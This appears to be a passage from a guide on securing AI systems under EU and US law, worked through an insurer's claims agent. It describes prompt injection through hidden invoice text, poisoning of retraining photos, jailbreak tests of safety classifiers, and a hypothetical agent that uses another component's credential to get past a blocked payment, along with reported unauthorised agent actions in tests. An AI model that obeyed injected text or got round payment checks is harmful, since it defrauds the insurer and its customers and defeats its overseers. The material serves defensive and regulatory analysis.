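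Experts discussed these difficulties at a July 2022 workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford researchers. Their 2023 report recommended extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI flaws and creating trusted ways to share information about incidents. It found no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI.

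MITRE has accepted confidential reports of AI incidents since 2024 and shares anonymised data with participants. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can mediate when a flaw affects many suppliers or a supplier doesn't respond. The October practices add a voluntary way to report both incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. None of these schemes requires a model's publisher to fix anything.

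### The risk to researchers

Suppose a researcher sends the insurer an invoice containing hidden text to see whether the agent will overpay by one euro. She intends to report the result, but her action looks exactly like attempted fraud. If the test exposes another customer's record, she may also have accessed data without authorization.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections. It has an exemption for security research, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. A developer can also close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use,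 which may end the project without a lawsuit.

Some countries have gone further. In December 2025, Portugal exempted researchers from punishment under its cybercrime law if they look for flaws only to improve security, do no more than the test requires, and promptly report what they find. Many tests cross borders, however, and researchers may not have this protection elsewhere in Europe.

Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids most of this risk because no one else's system is involved. This helps with testing the insurer's reader model but can't reveal a mistake in the insurer's payment rules.

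The insurer can reduce the risk for researchers by publishing a disclosure policy. It could offer test accounts with invented customers, list the systems that researchers may attack, require them to stop at the first real record, and promise not to sue them or report them to the police if they follow the rules. The promise binds only the insurer. Its cloud provider and the supplier of its rented model would have to give their own permission, so the insurer should state in the policy which parts of the system belong to them.

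## Turning laws and standards into controls and evidence

The insurer's promise not to sue researchers binds it because it chose to make that promise. The law imposes other duties whether or not the insurer agrees, and some official-looking documents aren't binding on anyone. A company that mistakes such documents for law may spend its budget on a voluntary checklist and miss a legal duty.

### Five kinds of rule

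| Kind of rule | Who has to follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Everyone the law covers | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security appropriate to the risk |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody, but following it helps to show compliance with a law | EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI |
| Other voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory | ETSI EN 304 223, on AI security |
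| Procurement term | The parties to the contract | A supplier promises 30 days' notice before replacing a rented model |
| Company policy | The company's own staff | Two people must approve any export of model weights |

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. As Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains, the regulator then treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption starts only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets the law.

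A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If the insurer's contract requires the supplier of its rented model to follow ETSI's standard, the supplier breaches the contract by not following it.

### Whether the claims system is high-risk

The security requirements in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is safety components and products covered by existing product laws, such as medical devices. The second is the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

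The insurer's system handles claims for damaged cars. Its classifier looks for fraud and its agent pays claims, but neither sets premiums or decides whom to insure. The system is therefore probably not high-risk. The Annex III entry on creditworthiness also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, which suggests that lawmakers did not think fraud detection alone justified the strictest rules.

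The answer could change if the insurer started selling health cover and used fraud scores or customers' medical letters to set the price. The pricing system would then be high-risk, and the classifier might count as part of it. The insurer should record its reasoning and review it whenever someone finds a new use for the system's outputs.

Other laws apply in any case. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, a duty enforceable since 2 August 2026. The GDPR protects the customer records. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required most EU insurers to manage the risks of their computer systems, test those systems, report major incidents and oversee their technology suppliers.

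### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider is responsible for this. A provider is an organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, including a company that builds a system for its own use.

Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system learns from its own earlier outputs. Article 15(5) requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, altered inputs, confidentiality attacks and model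 flaws.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500 points out that the new dates don't depend on whether standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from rebuilding old systems at once, but it could discourage them from improving security. For example, a company might bring an exempt agent under the Act by completely redesigning it to resist prompt injection.

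### Legal problems with the wording

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck examined how the Act's terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" relate to machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts most attacks under cybersecurity. A classifier's robust accuracy on attacked photos is therefore mainly evidence for the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for standards, so an engineer who searches for "robustness" could consult the wrong standard.

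The Act also leaves unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A claimant has permission to upload photos, though not to deceive the classifier with them. A contractor who mislabels training photos has permission to handle the data and may not be a third party. Recital 76 refers instead to "malicious third parties", which fits the claimant better but doesn't settle the contractor's position. A court would probably read Article 15(5) broadly, because the article names data poisoning, which insiders are well placed to carry out.

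The Act also doesn't specify how to balance accuracy against resistance to attack, although hardening a classifier usually makes it less accurate on ordinary photos.

*Making digital regulation work* (2025) defends part of this vagueness by explaining that the requirements are deliberately abstract and technical standards are supposed to make them specific. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves providers with little guidance until the standards exist.

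### From a legal duty to a record

Suppose the insurer chooses to hold its claims agent to Article 15(5). "Resist attempts to alter outputs" is too broad to test, so the insurer uses the narrower claim from its test plan, that no email or attachment can make the agent pay an account outside the customer record. The payment service is the control, and the insurer tests the claim by running the attacks in that plan. The evidence is a record of the release number, the attacks, the results and the name of the manager who accepted the results.

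An auditor can follow this chain backwards. She might choose a payment from March, find the release that made it and ask for that release's tests. If the insurer has a test report but no release number, the report may describe a system the insurer replaced months earlier.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5). It covers AI-specific security and leaves conventional matters, such as stolen passwords, to other standards. It is written for high-risk systems, but other organisations can use it too.

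The draft asks a provider to work through these steps:

1. **Circumstances.** Describe where and how the system operates and what needs protection. Claimants, for example, can upload edited files to the insurer.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** Find the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a classifier that learns from old claims.
3. **Threats.** Identify the attacks that could exploit them, such as a gang that puts the same sticker in all its photos.
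4. **Risks.** Combine the probability of each incident with the size of the loss, and decide which risks to accept.
5. **Measures.** Choose ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks.
6. **Testing.** Set the attacker's assumed knowledge and the pass mark, and decide which changes require a new test.
7. **Documentation.** Record the earlier steps and give users the security instructions they need.

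The table applies the five kinds of measure to the sticker attack.

| Measure | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep disputed and unchecked claims out of the retraining data |
| Detect | Look for objects that appear almost only in photos labelled honest |
| Respond | Go back to the last classifier trained without the suspect photos |
| Resolve | Remove those photos, retrain and repeat the tests |
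| Control | Check invoices against garage records, so that a fooled classifier can't approve a fraud by itself |

In the draft, "control" means limiting or managing the consequences of an attack over time. In ordinary security writing, the word is broader and covers all five rows.

The draft gives each of the five problems in Article 15(5) its own set of these measures. Threats to generative models share one clause, which starts on page 35 and ends by page 36. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but such a short clause has little room for detailed advice on the main threat to the insurer's agent.

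If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is useful because some defences don't exist for every kind of model. But an assessor then has to judge whether the justification is sound, since a confidently written one could hide a weak control.

### Where the draft stands

CEN-CENELEC opened the draft standard prEN 18282 for comment in May 2026. Consultation closed on 14 July in Lithuania and 15 July in Germany. A September copy of the list of standards from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still shows the draft as under development. In its October update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared and the rest were unfinished. A catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for prEN 18282, but the draft's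 cover states that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard".

The one harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. A provider that followed it fully would still have no presumption that its system meets Article 15.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October, about three months later. If prEN 18282 appears on the forecast date and takes as long to become a harmonised standard, providers will have its final text for almost 11 months before December 2027, but its legal benefit for only about seven and a half. Before that benefit applies, the Commission must decide that the standard satisfies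 the requirements it aims to cover.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting some AI standards skip their final vote after a positive consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first published version could contain errors that reviewers had already pointed out.

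### ETSI's baseline for any AI system

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 as a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard has 13 principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs | Developers and system operators |
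| Development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model | System operators |
| Deployment | 10: communication with users and others affected | Tell users how the system will use and store their data | System operators |
| Maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | System operators |
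| End of life | 13: disposal of data and models | Involve data custodians and securely delete data | Developers and system operators |

The insurer's open-weight model came with only a vague description of its training data. To claim that it follows ETSI's standard, the insurer may therefore have to document why it uses the model, assess the risk and add controls to compensate. It would also have to share the explanation with users in an accessible form. The standard requires testing before deployment but only recommends using independent testers.

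ETSI's standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It lists the Act as background reading, and the Commission hasn't cited the standard in the Official Journal for Article 15. It sets a baseline for all deployed AI systems and includes conventional security, while prEN 18282 concentrates on AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems. The insurer can use ETSI's standard now and compare its controls with prEN 18282 once CEN-CENELEC publishes the final text.

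### Four threats at the insurer

| Threat | Control | Test | Record | Provisions served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects a payment | The payment service takes the account from the customer record | Experts attack a test copy, and any payment to another account is a failure | Release number, attacks and payment log | ETSI 5.1.2-6 and 5.2.5-2; draft clause 10.6 |
| A gang poisons the retraining photos | Investigators check each batch before training | A tester plants 30 marked photos in a trial batch | Each photo's source, date and reviewer, and the number caught | ETSI 5.2.1-4.1; draft clauses 10.1 and 11.4 |
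| A claimant alters or reuses a photo | Software searches for duplicates and compares the damage with garage records | Testers submit edited, cropped and reused photos | Success rate for each trick and release | ETSI 5.1.2-2; draft clauses 10.3 and 11.5 |
| An employee sells the fine-tuned weights | Encryption, and two approvals for any export | One employee tries to export the weights alone | Access log and result of the attempt | ETSI 5.2.1-4.2; draft clause 10.4 |

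The controls and records in all four rows would also help meet Article 15(5) if the system became high-risk. For now, the provisions in the last column are voluntary, but the same controls and records help the insurer meet its existing duties under DORA and the GDPR. The insurer should keep one set of evidence and label each item with the laws it supports.

Even if investigators catch all 30 planted photos, the insurer can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 10% of photos like those. It would still know little about how often they would miss a subtler trigger.

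### The American route

The United States has no general AI security law, but NIST offers companies guidance. Its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies the outcomes in its widely used, voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AI used in customer service as an example of the first, which would include the insurer's agent.

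NIST is also planning a series of control overlays, IR 8605. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The insurer would need the overlays for predictive AI and single agents, and probably the one for developers.

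State laws are binding, but most companies that use AI fall outside the ones written for frontier models.

| Document or law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments | Nobody |
| Control overlays | A concept paper and one annotated outline, on predictive AI | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; requires reports of critical safety incidents | Developers of the largest AI models |
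| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; also requires incident reports | Large developers of such models |
| New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms | In force; require yearly compliance filings and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | Insurers, banks and others licensed by the state |
| California's cybersecurity audit rules | In force; first audit certifications due in April 2028 | Larger businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk |

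NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the US government's new term "super intelligence" for AI, gives the profile's status. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. Until NIST finishes these documents, an American buyer can take contract terms from them if the contract names the exact draft.

A European insurer with no American business falls outside all six. If it got a New York licence, the state's financial rules would matter far more to it than the laws on frontier models.

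### The dispute over mandatory rules

The best argument for mandatory rules is that a company doesn't bear all the costs of its failures. Suppose an insurer could pay €10,000 a year for a control that prevents a leak with a 10% chance of happening each year. The leak would cost the insurer €20,000 and its customers €500,000 in total. The control would save the insurer only €2,000 a year on average, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for it, even though it would save the insurer and its customers an average of €52,000 a year together.

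Mandatory rules also make someone accountable, and Italy has gone furthest in this. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that since 30 September 2026 Italy has had criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI. Such penalties may persuade managers to take security seriously, but could also discourage them from documenting their doubts.

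Opponents point to the cost, much of which is no lower for a small business. If testing and paperwork cost €100,000 a year, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month pays about €0.83 per claim, while a competitor with 500 claims a month pays nearly €17. Reading the rules can also cost money, since the German standards body charges at least €149.80 for the CEN-CENELEC draft.

Standards also take a long time to write. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, and CEN-CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, it will have taken three years and eight months. In a newsletter on the delays, Adam Leon Smith notes that regulators wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. The committee therefore had to define good practice while researchers were still breaking the proposed defences.

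Supporters can reply that Article 15 will age more slowly than the standard because it doesn't name particular products or techniques. That helps a regulator more than an engineer who wants to know which tests are sufficient.

There is also a dispute about who makes these decisions. In May 2025, a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI standards committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness. If companies help write a standard they must follow, readers should be able to find out which ones. Their involvement is still useful because they know which controls work in practice.

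The case for mandatory rules is strongest where failures hurt outsiders and a simple control is known to work. Limits on what an agent may read and pay meet both conditions. The case is weaker for requiring a particular kind of adversarial training for every classifier, because the insurer's own figures suggest that such training might cost it more in false alarms than it saved in fraud.

### What audits achieve

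The evidence on security audits is encouraging but weak. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic security controls, and the British government reports that certified organisations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls probably help, but careful organisations are also more likely to seek a certificate. The figure covers ordinary cybersecurity, so it can't show whether certification would stop attacks on models.

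A certified organization can still have a serious security weakness. The American retailer Target said that assessors had certified it under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had stolen details of about 40 million cards. The case shows that a certificate doesn't guarantee security in the following months, though one case can't show that the standard was useless.

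New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but employers have discretion over whether their tools fall within the law's scope. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Because of that discretion, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since providers make the first decision about whether their systems are high-risk.

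The EU AI Act lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing, so a high-risk system may never be audited by an outsider. Market surveillance authorities can investigate later, but they may not know which systems to examine.

When the insurer does hire an auditor, it should pay for more than a review of documents. An auditor who checks 60 payments and finds no breach of the rules can't rule out a breach rate just under 5%, or almost 500 breaches in a month with 10,000 payments. Software can check the account number on every payment, which leaves the auditor time to test whether the software works. She should choose several attacks herself, run them against the current release and compare the payment service's log with the insurer's own report.

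## Writing security rules that people and models apply alike

Software can check the account number on every payment because the rule about accounts leaves nothing to interpret. Most security rules do need interpretation. The insurer's staff handbook includes the rule "do not disclose customer data unnecessarily", which a claims handler, an auditor and a language model could apply to the same email and reach different answers. Linguists can explain why a sentence has several readings, and engineers can turn one of them into an automated test, but someone with authority over company policy has to choose which one.

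### One rule in four forms

Suppose the insurer lets an agent write to garages. The handbook's rule then exists in four forms.

| Form | Wording | Who or what applies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | "Do not disclose customer data unnecessarily" | Employees and auditors | People draw the line in different places |
| System prompt | "Tell a garage only what it needs for the repair" | The model that drafts the emails | The model may misjudge the need or obey a hostile email instead |
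| Filter | Hold any email to a garage that contains medical or bank details | A trained classifier | It misses some details and holds some harmless emails |
| Permission check | Send a verified garage only the name, registration number and damage photos for its own claim | Ordinary software | It can't make a justified exception |

Neither the filter nor the permission check accounts for the word "unnecessarily". If a disabled customer drives with hand controls, the garage may need to know about the disability to refit them properly. The handbook allows this disclosure, but the filter holds the email and the permission check blocks it. The permission check can also make the opposite error, passing a damage photo that shows the customer's child in the back seat even though the garage has no need to see the child.

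The insurer should therefore send blocked emails to an employee who can make exceptions. It should also record which handbook sentence each check implements, so that engineers know which checks to change when someone rewrites a sentence.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing context

A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Customer data" can mean data about a customer or data that a customer supplied. If a customer's accident report contains the other driver's phone number, a rule that protects customer data covers that number only under the second meaning. Defining customer data as any personal information in a claim file, whoever it describes, removes the ambiguity.

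"Unnecessarily" is vague, which means it has clear cases but no sharp boundary between them. A garage needs the damage photos but not the medical letter. The customer's account of the accident is a hard case, because the speed of the impact may help a mechanic look for hidden damage, but the argument afterward won't. Defining "necessary" as "what a reasonable mechanic would need" only moves the vagueness to "reasonable". The insurer can draw a somewhat arbitrary line, such as allowing one sentence about the impact, or name a person to decide.

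Sometimes a rule is clear but the message lacks a fact needed to apply it. For example, a solicitor writes that she represents a customer and asks for the claim file. If the customer appointed her, she needs the file, but if not, sending it is a serious breach. The agent has to be able to check whether the customer has signed an authorisation. Without that check, even a more capable model with a better-worded rule could only guess.

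When reviewers disagree, the insurer should ask each of them for a reason. Different definitions suggest ambiguity, different opinions about how much is too much suggest vagueness, and answers that begin "it depends whether" suggest missing context.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 100 outgoing emails. Each flags 20 as breaches of the rule, and they agree on 84 of the 100. Both must then have flagged the same 12 emails and passed the same 72, and each flagged eight that the other passed.

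An agreement rate of 84% sounds good, but reviewers who flagged emails at random would also agree often, because most emails pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flag 20% at random would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of emails and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

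The correction matters more when breaches are rare. If each reviewer flagged only two emails and they agreed on 98, kappa would be 0.49, almost the same as before. Samples this small also give only rough estimates. For the reviewers who agreed on 84 emails, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.28 to 0.72.

The insurer can have a model label the same emails. If the two people agree with a kappa of 0.50 and the model also reaches 0.50 with each of them, the model is about as consistent as another employee, and the rule needs revision. If the people reach 0.90 but the model reaches only 0.50 with each of them, the problem is more likely to be the model or its prompt. Kappa can't show who is right, since two reviewers who learned the same mistake can agree perfectly. At €5 per email for each reviewer, the exercise costs €1,000.

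### Training a filter from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from written rules. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category, and the developers add translated and reworded versions. Two classifiers learn from these examples. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through. The permitted list is essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

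Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with prizes of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail an unprotected model gives, though some people extracted some harmful information. That version refused far too many honest requests. A later version, which did not go through this human test, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

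*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a successor to the 2025 system that uses less computation. It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A small classifier screens the exchanges and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The paper's 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to its own single-stage design, not the 2025 system. Anthropic developed and tested both systems itself.

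At a rate of 0.05%, a filter would hold about five of the insurer's 9,950 honest claims a month, and at 0.38% about 38. The insurer shouldn't expect rates that low for its disclosure rule. Few ordinary conversations touch on chemical weapons, but nearly every email to a garage contains some customer data, so many honest messages would be close to what the rule forbids.

### Models that read the policy

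To change the rule in a trained filter, the developer has to generate new examples and train again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that avoid this by reading a developer's policy each time they classify a message. The insurer could edit a sentence of the policy and apply the new rule to the next email, though it should test the edit as it would a new release.

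The models are flexible but not very accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one scored 46.3% on an internal OpenAI test covering multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. That score doesn't translate directly into an error rate for one rule, so the insurer would need to measure that on its own emails. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed adds that the models can need too much computing power and time to be used on every message.

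These models also write out their reasoning, which can help auditors find badly worded rules but isn't proof of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the problems observed.

The insurer has few labelled examples, so a model that reads the policy is a sensible start. If a lightweight filter sent it 5% of each month's 10,000 emails, the model would read 500. Employees could correct its verdicts, and the corrected labels could later train a faster classifier.

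### From prose to permissions

Some of the rule needs no interpretation once an engineer has translated it. Progent, a 2025 research system, lets developers write conditions on an agent's tools and the values it passes to them. Ordinary software then allows or blocks each call, and a language model can help to draft the conditions. For emails to garages, a simplified version might be:

```
allow send(claim, recipient, fields)
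  if recipient is claim.verified_garage
  and fields contains only name, registration, damage_photos
```

The check gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and can't be swayed by argument. But it also repeats any translation error every time. If an engineer mistakenly adds the date of birth to the permitted fields and the agent sends 3,000 emails a month to garages, the agent may disclose up to 3,000 dates of birth a month. A tired employee would make that mistake only some of the time. Someone other than the translator, whether a person or a model, should therefore test the conditions on emails that staff have already judged.

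Strict conditions also block legitimate work. CaMeL's policy checks, for example, cut completed banking tasks by almost half. Gekker and colleagues want agents' permissions to be "granular and governable by policy". Granular permissions block fewer legitimate tasks, but each one adds a sentence that somebody has to translate correctly.

### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

Courts have dealt with unclear rules for centuries, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying some of the courts' methods to models. The paper focuses mainly on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles. If the model interprets a principle differently across cases, it learns from inconsistent verdicts.

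They illustrate the problem with a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. After hearing about an epidemic and a lockdown, the model followed one possible reading of the rule and shut a couple in the lift to protect them.

Legal systems limit this freedom when they write rules and when they apply them. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and American courts can strike down laws that are too vague to guide behaviour. Judges follow earlier decisions and use canons, general principles for reading legal texts. A narrow, textualist reading keeps close to a rule's words, while a broad, purposivist one follows its purpose. Under a narrow reading, the insurer's agent could tell a garage that a customer "can't collect the car until she can walk again", because the agent has not shared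 a medical record. That sentence would count as disclosing medical information under a broad reading.

To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in over 85%.

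They then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and tested 12 canons on 5,000 conversations, telling all the models to use the same canon each time. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no canon. How much a canon helped depended on the rule. The comparison somewhat favours the canons, because the researchers chose rules on which the models had disagreed most without one.

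In a separate experiment, a small model rewrote rules, and another model applied each version 12 times, once with each canon. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. A rule that began "respect everyone's privacy" became "not infringe upon anyone's privacy", and its average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. One dissenting verdict out of 12 gives an entropy of about 0.41, so the drop is like going from one dissenter in 83% of conversations to one in 23%.

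**People and models can agree on how to apply a bad rule.** A rule that forbade all disclosure would produce perfect agreement and make the agent useless. As He and colleagues accept, their method doesn't guarantee what the rule's author intended. Rewriting can also narrow a duty without making the change obvious. If a rule to "respect privacy" is changed to "not infringe" it, the agent might no longer have to warn a customer who has sent bank details to the wrong address. Seven people checked the rewrites, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones the paper selected. Yet for a rule on torture, the paper's text and its list of revisions give different wordings as the original.

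The experiment also measured agreement only among models, and in the rewriting test only among 12 prompts to one model, so it can't show whether a company's staff would agree with the models. The researchers chose the 12 canons ad hoc. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn objected to relying on canons at all, arguing in 1950 that nearly every canon has an opposite that a judge can cite instead. Someone still has to choose between the two. A court publishes its reasons for the choice and may face an appeal, but a line in a system prompt has neither safeguard unless the company adds them.

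Precedent is probably the most useful method for the insurer to borrow. When an employee decides a hard case, such as the hand controls, she can record the facts, the decision and the reason. The insurer can use that record as training material for staff, as an example in the system prompt and the filter's training data, and as a test case for the permission check. He et al. didn't test this, so the insurer should measure kappa again on new emails to see whether it helps.

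### Who instructed the agent

Definitions also affect who has to answer for an incident. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The American practices published in October 2026 fill this gap with the term "control incident", which covers significant actions an agent takes without instruction that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed.

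The National Law Review explains that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore treat an act caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's system.

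The table applies the definition to four emails that reach a claims agent with broad permissions.

| Email | What the agent does | Who directed it | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text orders it to send a customer's medical letter to a stranger | Sends the letter | The attacker | Not primarily |
| A customer asks why his repair is late | Sends his medical letter to the garage, to hurry it along | Nobody | Yes, if the breach is significant |
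| Hidden text orders a €500 payment, which the software blocks | Finds another component's credential and pays with it | The attacker ordered the payment but didn't mention the credential | Unclear |
| A customer asks it to send the file to his wife, which policy forbids | Sends the file | The customer, who is neither operator nor adversary | Yes, on a literal reading |

The blocked payment shows that the word "uninstructed" is vague, because the definition doesn't settle whether an order to reach a goal covers every means of reaching it. The honest customer's case looks more like an oversight, since few people would call an act uninstructed when a customer had asked for it.

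Separating these causes is useful because they need different repairs. After an injection, the insurer has to cut the path from hostile text to the tool. After an uninstructed act, a developer may need to change the model's training, and the agencies warn against doing so in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. Uninstructed acts are also a real problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result isn't a failure rate for ordinary products.

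However, responders rarely know the cause at first. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, made this objection. During an incident, an investigator has the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, but not its intent. The insurer should therefore classify an incident first by what happened and which limit the agent crossed, then add the cause later and allow "unknown" as an answer.

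The practices don't assign liability, but their definitions are likely to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, according to The National Law Review. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's model agrees to pay for losses from "control incidents". If hidden text led the agent to make 50 payments of €500, the supplier could refuse to cover the €25,000, arguing that an attacker had instructed the agent. The insurer could avoid this dispute if the contract covered any payment or disclosure that the insurer's written policy forbids, whatever the cause, but the supplier would probably charge more.

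### Terms that still have several meanings

"Control" has at least three meanings in this field. Security engineers use it for any protective measure, the draft European standard uses it for limiting the consequences of an attack over time, and the American practices use it for an operator's hold over an agent. "Misuse" is also ambiguous. In NIST's taxonomy, it means getting around an owner's restrictions. Lin and colleagues also apply it to harm without an attacker, as when someone relies on a model's mistaken medical advice.

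Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security problem because somebody intends it. They add that a model trained to be too trusting has a safety flaw, which the attacker exploits. One hostile email can therefore appear in a security team's statistics, a safety team's or both, so adding the two totals may count it twice.

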